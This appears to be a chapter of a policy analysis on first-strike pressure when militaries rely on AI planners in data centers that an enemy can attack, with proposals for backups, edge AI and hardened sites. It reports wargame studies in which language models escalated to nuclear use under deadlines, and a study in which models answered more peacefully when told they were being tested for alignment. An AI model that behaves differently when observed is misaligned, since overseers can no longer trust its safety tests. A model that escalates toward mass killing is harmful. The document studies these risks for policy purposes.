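The record for nuclear weapons is even thinner. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo against using them may only appear strong because of survivorship bias, since every nuclear crisis so far has ended without their use. Even ten independent crises without a nuclear attack would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to 26 percent per crisis.

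### Israel and Egypt in 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent nearly all its combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields, keeping about a dozen at home for defense. The Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, many commanders were still on their way to work, and most planes stood in the open. By midday Israel had destroyed about 300 Egyptian planes, mostly on the ground, and the Egyptian army in the Sinai had to fight without air cover.

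The 1967 Six-Day War is the clearest case of how exposed forces can reward the side that attacks first. Egypt's air force was exposed, and so was Israel's, which depended on a handful of bases within a few minutes' flight of its enemies. Israel's generals had rehearsed the attack for years and feared losing surprise if the government waited.

The vulnerable airfields only partly explain Israel's decision. In May, Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt at the end of the month. Israel had called up so many reservists that its economy was close to a standstill, and diplomacy had not reopened the straits. Historians mostly attribute the decision to these pressures. The airfields help explain why the generals were confident of a quick victory and wanted to attack soon.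 In Ellsberg's terms, the value of waiting was falling and the advantage of striking first was still high.

Historians also disagree about whether Israel's leaders expected an Egyptian attack. In late May 1967, President Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister that American intelligence saw none coming and that Israel would win easily if one did. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that he didn't think Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who had been a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment had not proved an attack was imminent. Begin was then defending a war of choice in Lebanon, so he had a reason to describe the 1967 war as one too. If he and Rabin were right, the 1967 war, the best example on Reiter's list, was partly preventive.

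Egypt chose not to strike first, even though its aircraft were the most exposed and it should have felt the strongest pressure to use them before they were destroyed. By Egyptian accounts, Nasser warned his commanders on 2 June that Israel would probably attack within days. His air force chief objected to waiting, but Nasser decided to let Israel attack first, largely because he feared that the United States would intervene if Egypt did. He also badly underestimated how much he would lose.

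Israel faced a similar choice in October 1973, when it learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. The chief of staff asked to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she expected to need American help and thought she would be less likely to get it if Israel fired first.

Egypt's and Israel's decisions in 1967 fit the results of the cyber wargame. Egypt held back although its air force was exposed, and Israel attacked an enemy it could cripple in a morning. A government whose automated planner is exposed may therefore have more to fear from its rival's temptation to attack than from its own. The data-center strikes of 2026 can't be used to test this, because each came after a war had begun.

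### Language models with a deadline

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models in simulated conflicts. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The models Rivera and colleagues tested are now long out of date.

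Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move, and then chose its actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won.

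In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. In one deadline game, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lower level of attack and the game's rule for random accidents raised the attack to the maximum.

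On Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 under a deadline, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Claude and Gemini hardly changed because they were already aggressive without a deadline.

One scenario closely resembles the use-it-or-lose-it problem. According to its prompt, the enemy may launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate, and whoever hesitates faces annihilation. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. In another game, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by pulling its forces back. Its opponent, Gemini, de-escalated in response, and Claude gradually built up an advantage and won.

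In Ellsberg's formula, that prompt sets the risk of attack close to 1, well above the critical risk, so anyone who believed it would have reason to strike. Gemini's choice therefore shows that a model can act on alarming information, but not that it would find the same danger in ordinary intelligence reports. Claude's response is more useful to a military staff because Claude questioned the warning before acting on it.

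The game's rules also favored escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action on a turn usually gained territory, and killing people did not lower a model's score. No model made a concession in 21 games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the games can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

A deadline is also a poor model for the loss of a planner. When Payne's games end, nobody can retaliate and the score is final, so a losing player has little to lose by gambling on the last turn. A war continues after an enemy destroys the planner, and the army that gambled still faces the consequences. Unlike a deadline, the planner's loss has no known date. At a loss rate of 5 percent a day, a planner lasts 20 days on average, but on any given day it will probably survive to the next.

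### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 nuclear crises and asked each question five times. Fewer than 2 percent of the answers recommended using nuclear weapons, although models recommended nuclear threats more often. In some versions, the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This made three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. GPT-5.2 was one of them, but its rate rose by only 4.2 percentage points.

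That is a small change for a model that behaved so differently under Payne's deadlines. High stakes alone may not explain the change in Payne's games, which also had a last turn and an opponent who kept gaining ground. But the comparison is loose, since Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no time limit and no opponent who responded.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A commander who asked such a planner only once might get a recommendation it would not repeat. Language can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

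Models also give more peaceful answers when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. Adding one sentence that said the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered every model's score and brought the average down to about 7. An automated military planner that looks restrained in an official safety test may therefore be less restrained in actual use.

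Chupilkin also varied the facts of each case, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Without the added sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. Expecting to lose a planner would directly affect such a judgment, because the loss would lower the chance of success later in the war.

In all three studies, models acted as or advised national leaders in short fictional crises. An automated planner inside a headquarters would have more data, narrower instructions and officers who could reject its plans. The studies show how strongly a prompt can change a model's choices, but not how often a working planner would recommend a first strike.

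### A test with the planner at risk

None of these experiments includes a threat to the planner's own data center. A direct test would start before any fighting and give every team the same crisis, forces and automated planner. The teams would differ only in what they learned about how safe the planner was from attack. The last column below gives the result Ellsberg's formula predicts.

| What the team learns about its planner | Expected number of first strikes |
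|---|---|
| The enemy can't reach it | The baseline |
| The enemy can destroy it, but the staff can plan almost as well | About the same |
| The enemy will destroy it in any war, and the staff plan badly | Slightly fewer |
| The enemy will destroy it only if he attacks first, and the staff plan badly | More |

If teams also attacked more often in the third case, they would be reacting to the fear of a loss that a first strike couldn't prevent. Better briefings might then help as much as better air defenses. If teams didn't attack more often even in the fourth case, the worry about exposed planners would look exaggerated.

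The game could also vary whether the team can destroy the enemy's planner, since the cyber wargame's results suggest that this may matter more than the safety of the team's own planner. Another version could compare a planner that is certain to fail on day 20 with one that has a 5 percent chance of failing each day. Both last 20 days on average, so any difference in the results would come from the deadline.

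Players would need realistic alternatives to war, such as moving the planner, copying it, storing plans, negotiating, or giving authority to subordinates. A game that offers only attacking and waiting would exaggerate the pressure to attack. The scoring should give peace a value and account for deaths.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental wargames that show how people and machines decide together under pressure. In a test of an automated planner, some teams would work with the planner, others would work without it, and the planner would also play alone. The organizers should record the planner's advice separately from the commander's decision, so that they can tell which produced an attack. They should also ask the planner each question several times and not tell it that it is being tested.

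A study's format could also affect its results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used a survey and a wargame to examine whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. A short questionnaire about automated planners with vulnerable infrastructure might likewise overstate the danger that they would strike first.

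Finding enough people would be difficult. To reliably detect a rise in first strikes from 10 to 25 percent of teams, the organizers would need about 100 teams for each case in the table, or 400 in all. Schneider and colleagues had 115 teams. Language models could play every variation thousands of times at little cost. Human teams could then play only the third and fourth cases, in which the enemy can destroy the planner and only the effect of striking first differs.

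## Measures that reduce the pressure, and what they cost

A government can ease the pressure to strike first by making its automated planner harder to disable, reducing the harm if the enemy disables it anyway, or reducing what either side gains from attacking first. Ellsberg's formula gives a rough way to compare these measures. In the earlier example, a state that could save its planner only by striking first had a critical risk of 0.60, while a state with a safe planner had 0.86. The closer a measure brings the first state's critical risk to 0.86, the more it helps.

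### Copies at several sites

Keeping the model weights at several sites lowers the chance of losing the planner. Suppose a state has four sites, any of which could do all the planning, and an enemy attack has a 50 percent chance of disabling each one. If those chances are independent, the attack has about a 6 percent chance of disabling all four. If there is also a 20 percent chance of a single fault that disables all four together, the chance of losing the planner rises to 25 percent (20 percent plus 6 percent of the remaining 80).

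With a single site, the state's critical risk would be 0.71. Four independent sites would raise it to 0.83, but the shared fault lowers it to 0.77. Adding four more sites would reduce the chance of total loss only from 25 to about 20 percent, while removing the shared fault would reduce it to 6 percent. A state that already has several sites should therefore look for faults they share before it builds another.

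Data centers may share a power grid, an administrator's password, a software update or hardware. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers depend on some components from China, which an adversary could exploit. Data centers may also be close together. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports an estimate by a former head of Yandex Ukraine that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in or near Moscow. One wave of drones could therefore threaten many of them.

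Backup copies have worked well for civilian services. Ukraine's digital minister said that government services kept running even though many data centers in Kyiv had stopped working, because the state kept backups abroad and underground (UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*). A classified planner can be moved to fewer sites. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, argues that a cloud company loses its ability to shift work between regions if a government has embedded classified systems too deeply in the company's sites to move them under fire.

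Each additional copy of the planner's weights also gives spies another chance to steal them. If each site independently has a 5 percent chance of a theft in a given year, four sites have about a 19 percent chance of at least one. A rival with the weights could learn how the planner tends to respond to a feint. Keeping everything in one place isn't safe either. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) describes how South Korea merged more than a thousand military computer systems into one data center, from which North Korean hackers took about 235 gigabytes of classified files in 2016.

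The copies can also disagree if the links between two sites fail. Each copy continues with the data it last received, and both may send the same tanker aircraft to different places. The simplest remedy is to decide in advance which site is in charge and let the others plan only for forces they can still reach. This leaves some aircraft idle but prevents crews from receiving two sets of orders.

### Planning without the cloud

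An army can also run smaller models close to their users, a practice called edge AI. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes it as running the algorithms on small local servers or on the device itself, without a cloud connection. This reduces the harm of losing the main planner, though it doesn't protect the planner itself. If local models recover half of the planner's value, the loss falls from 30 points to 15 and the critical risk rises from 0.60 to 0.71, the same increase that halving the chance of loss would give.

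The US Marine Corps is working on part of this problem through Project Dynamis, which connects troops, sensors and weapons in a shared data network. The project is to evaluate software from a company called Ditto that links radios, phones and drones directly, so that they can exchange data and run AI tools locally when the cloud is out of reach. In Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, Eric Hanft of Ditto says that two devices that can communicate only through a server cannot reach each other if that server is lost.

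The Marines have agreed only to evaluate the software. Their documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found it hard to learn whether any test had cut off the cloud. The Marine Corps says the project team worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven's data over poor connections. That would help units that still have a weak link to Maven, but it doesn't show that they could plan without one. In 2024 the colonel then leading Dynamis called the cloud "the critical requirement" for the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces.

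A unit that loses its link also loses fresh data. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells AI systems for these conditions, says a local node can keep using its last approved model and store what it detects until the link returns. But he warns that choosing targets from partial or stale data is risky, and that local supply decisions may not suit the wider force. Defense One reports that Anthropic argued against using its tools in battle partly because language models may invent information to fill gaps in their data.

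Local hardware is expensive but affordable for a large army. Kaluderovic estimates that a computing node able to manage a battalion's autonomous systems would cost about $5 million, including protection, backup power and cooling. A hundred nodes would cost about $500 million. She recommends combining them with large models in allied countries, protected data centers at home, and simple processing on the drones.

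Moving models out of the cloud also weakens a control on fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its military contracts would not permit them, because such weapons "would require edge deployment". An army that puts a capable model on its own trucks gains a planner that an enemy can't easily disconnect, but removes the technical barrier that OpenAI's assurance relied on.

### Underground and scattered sites

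The United Arab Emirates had planned to put five gigawatts of AI computing on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials began to revise the design after the Iranian attacks, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Sources said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final or how it would affect costs. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

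Russia's digital ministry published its own recommendations in October. The strictest apply to sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The ministry wants the most important sites built underground or in bunkers, and existing sites made harder to see from the air. An underground data center costs 30 to 40 percent more to build than an ordinary one. Experts expect Russia to have only five to ten by 2031, each with a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts (UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*).

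Those sites would be far too small to train leading models, but they could hold a planner. Five megawatts can power about 50 racks at 100 kilowatts each, and a planner for a sizable staff needs only a modest number. A government that can't afford to bury its whole AI industry could still bury what it needs in the first month of a war. The site's cables, fuel supply and any cooling equipment on the surface would still be vulnerable.

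Ukraine is also preparing a data center abroad with embassy-like status, modeled on Estonia's in Luxembourg. Russia could not destroy it without attacking another country. But Ukraine's rules forbid storing classified information abroad, and its deputy digital minister insists that a copy of state data remain at home, according to UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data*. The foreign site could therefore keep the tax office running but could not legally hold most of the data a military planner needs.

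### Air defense

Interceptors and jammers also lower the chance of losing the planner, but they are scarce. In September 2026, when Ukraine was short of air-defense weapons, Russia struck ten data centers in Kyiv, according to the Ukrainian prime minister, cited in Reuters' *Russia steps up attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Kyiv says*. An air-defense battery that guards a server hall can't protect a distant power station or stop hackers.

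Mediocre air defense can even increase the pressure to strike first. Suppose the enemy has ten drones, any one of which can disable the planner, and a first strike would destroy seven of them. The table uses the same values for peace and war as before.

| Share of drones the defenses stop | Planner survives if the enemy attacks first | Planner survives if the state attacks first | Critical risk |
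|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 11% | 51% | 0.77 |
| 99% | 90% | 97% | 0.84 |

With no defenses, the state loses its planner whichever side attacks first, so a first strike can't save it. Defenses that stop 80 percent of drones would probably fail against ten but have about an even chance against three, which gives the state a reason to destroy seven of the ten first. Cold War critics made a similar objection to missile defenses, which would have worked better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. Only very good defenses bring the critical risk back up to just below its level with no defenses.

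### Staff who can take over

Staff trained to plan without the automated planner reduce the harm of an outage whatever its cause, including a jammed link, a hacked platform or a dispute with a supplier. If practice lets officers recover two-thirds of the planner's value, the loss from an outage falls from 30 points to 10 and the critical risk rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Trained officers can also take over while engineers check whether an enemy has tampered with the planner, so leaders don't have to choose between relying on a suspect planner and having no plans.

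The main drawback is time. A headquarters that planned by hand one day a month would spend about 5 percent of its working days on it. It would also have to maintain the older tools that Maven is replacing, and commanders would have to accept slower work on those days. Measuring the slowdown would let leaders estimate the harm of losing Maven instead of guessing. Some of these rehearsals should be unannounced, because officers who know the date will collect the data beforehand.

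Stored plans also need upkeep. Each should list the conditions it depends on and a date after which staff should check it before using it. Stealing the plans would reveal what the army intends to do, whereas stealing the planner's weights would reveal only how the planner works. The content of the plans also affects crisis stability. Stored plans for opening attacks make it easier to strike first and manage without the planner afterwards, while plans for dispersing aircraft, restoring communications and holding a defensive line mainly help the side that waits.

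### Making the planner show its reasons

A commander should know whether a recommendation to hurry depends on the planner's own expected loss. One rule would require the planner to compare its options twice, once with its estimated loss rate and once with a rate of zero, and to report both results. In the earlier example, the planner recommended the fast plan over the slow one at a loss rate of 5 percent. At a rate of zero, the slow plan scores 80 points and the fast plan 50.

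The planner should also report the loss rate at which its advice changes, which was about 4.6 percent. A commander who sees that the case for attacking today depends on the difference between 4.6 and 5 percent can ask where the 5 percent came from. A third comparison could assume that trained staff take over, an assumption that made waiting the better choice at any loss rate.

The rule makes a government less likely to attack because of a bad estimate that nobody noticed, but it does not change the danger to the planner or the harm of losing it. The extra comparisons would usually take only seconds or minutes. No armed force appears to have published a rule of this kind.

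A planner that learned during training to prefer quick results may have no explicit loss rate that designers could set to zero. Officers could test for this preference by running the planner on past exercises, telling it that its data center is safe, and counting how often it still recommends acting quickly. Designers could instead make the planner indifferent to interruption, but it would then have no reason to prepare a handover.

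### When contact is lost

Forces also need instructions for when they can no longer reach headquarters. Hellander says a drone without a link follows a failsafe that people approved in advance. Depending on the mission, it may finish a limited task, return, hold its position or land. He distinguishes operating without a connection, a technical matter, from operating without human authority, a legal and political choice.

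A rule against starting new attacks after losing contact would prevent a broken cable from starting a war. It resembles the Cold War fail-safe procedure for bombers. But an enemy who knows the rule can stop an offensive by jamming communications. Forces could defend themselves and complete attacks that a commander had already approved, within limits of time and place, but the enemy would still gain something by cutting communications.

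Predelegation to machines removes that gain. As when Eisenhower predelegated authority to his commanders, an enemy has less reason to destroy the headquarters if retaliation will follow anyway, and the owner's leaders have less reason to hurry.

But a headquarters can go silent without being attacked. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 2 percent chance that an attack will silence the headquarters and a 10 percent chance that an ordinary fault will. A machine that retaliated whenever the headquarters went silent would be wrong about five times in six, and it would have a 10 percent chance of starting a war by mistake. Suppose the machine also needs a signal from blast sensors that detect 90 percent of attacks and give a false alarm 1 percent of the time. The chance of a mistaken war then falls to 0.1 percent, but only if the sensors fail independently of the headquarters. A power failure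 or an intruder that affects both could raise it again. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system required both kinds of evidence and a human decision.

In Schelling's first model, both sides attack if each side's chance of making an unjustified attack exceeds a limit. If predelegation lowers the value of a surprise attack from 0.7 to 0.5, that limit rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the machines' errors also raise the chance of an unjustified attack from 0.2 to 0.4, that chance is 0.1 below the limit, as it was before. If they raise it to 0.55, both sides attack.

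Giving machines narrower authority avoids much of this risk. They could be allowed to shoot down incoming drones, start a backup planner or move aircraft to other airfields when contact fails. They would not need permission to attack another country's territory. A mistake would waste some fuel or ammunition or, in the worst case, destroy a friendly aircraft.

### Separating military and civilian computing

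Running an automated military planner in its own data center would avoid making targets of hospitals' and banks' systems that would otherwise share the site. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that states must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, but leaves open whether this requires physically separate data centers. Backup sites don't settle the legal problem because, according to UNIDIR, an attacker must judge the military advantage of destroying a data center without regard to any backups.

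Separation would also prevent some misunderstandings. An enemy who wanted to disrupt payments would be less likely to hit a headquarters' planner by accident, and his attack would look less like the opening of a larger war. But if the planner has its own building, he knows where it is and can destroy it without much fear of harming civilians. Separation therefore raises the chance of losing the planner unless the state also spends more on protecting it. The planner would also lose access to the large reserve of commercial machines that helped Yandex recover.

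A compromise is to run the planner in separate military sites and reserve some commercial capacity for emergencies. This might postpone the mixing of military and civilian work until the first wartime emergency. The reserved commercial site could become a lawful target when the planner started running there, or perhaps earlier, since UNIDIR includes an object's purpose among the things that can make it a military objective.

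Moving the planner to a neutral country would deter some attackers, but it could also draw that country into the war. UNIDIR points out that an enemy might then feel compelled to strike far outside the war zone to cut off its opponent's computing.

### Promises not to attack

Two governments could agree not to attack certain data centers, as India and Pakistan have done for their nuclear installations. Under that agreement, the two countries have exchanged lists of the installations every January since 1992. Nuclear reactors suit such an agreement because they are easy to recognize and an attack could spread radiation across the border.

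Data centers are harder to put on a list of protected sites because their use can change without any visible work. Inspectors can count racks and measure electricity, but the same racks can switch from holding hospital records to holding a war plan within hours. To verify how a site is used, inspectors would need to see its software and data, which would reveal the owner's customers or plans. If a government hid a military planner at a listed site and the rival found out, the hospital records there would probably lose their protection too.

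Bombing a listed site would be easy to detect, whereas hacking might stay hidden for months and be hard to trace. A promise not to bomb is therefore easier to enforce than a promise not to hack, but it covers only part of the danger. Automated military planners are poor candidates for any list, because their owners won't want to reveal where they are and a government that has decided on war gains most by breaking the promise on the first day. The best candidates are purely civilian sites and, if governments were willing to identify them, sites that help control nuclear weapons, since neither side should want the other to lose that control.

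UNIDIR wants governments and companies to use a new UN forum on digital security to discuss voluntary norms for such infrastructure. These norms wouldn't solve the inspection problem, but they could establish which attacks other governments would condemn.

### Can protection look like preparation?

A government about to attack would first protect its planner against retaliation by starting the backup sites, dispersing its staff and moving air defenses toward its data centers. It would take the same steps if it only feared an attack.

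Suppose that in a crisis a rival thinks an attack is 10 percent likely, then sees the other government take these protective steps. If that government would take them 90 percent of the time when it plans to attack and 30 percent of the time when it does not, the rival should raise its estimate to 25 percent. If it would take them 90 percent of the time whatever it intends, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Regular, announced exercises therefore make protection less alarming, and permanent protection is better still because nothing has to change in a crisis.

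Defense and attack can become hard to separate, as in Rough's proposals. He wants the United States to spread its computing across distant sites so that no single strike can disable it. He also wants Congress to authorize some preemptive cyber operations, and he warns that unclear legal limits on such operations invite miscalculation. A Chinese official who read both proposals might reasonably see preparation to disable China's data centers and survive the retaliation. The dispersed sites would look much less threatening without the preemptive authority.

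The rival's suspicion may have some basis even if the government intends only to protect itself. In the Ellsberg example, protecting a planner that the enemy would otherwise destroy in any war lowered the state's critical risk slightly, from 0.90 to 0.86. But it also removed the rival's gain from destroying the planner, which is the more dangerous temptation if the cyber wargame is a good guide.

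Construction creates another risk, because a rival can see that a planner it can reach today will soon be inside a mountain. If the rival expects to be much weaker once the work is finished, it has a reason to launch a preventive attack before then. In Fearon's model, a settlement was possible when the loss of power was small, but not when it was large and rapid. A state therefore gives its rival less reason to attack if it moves its planner in stages, while the rival protects its own at a similar pace, than if it plans to move everything at once.
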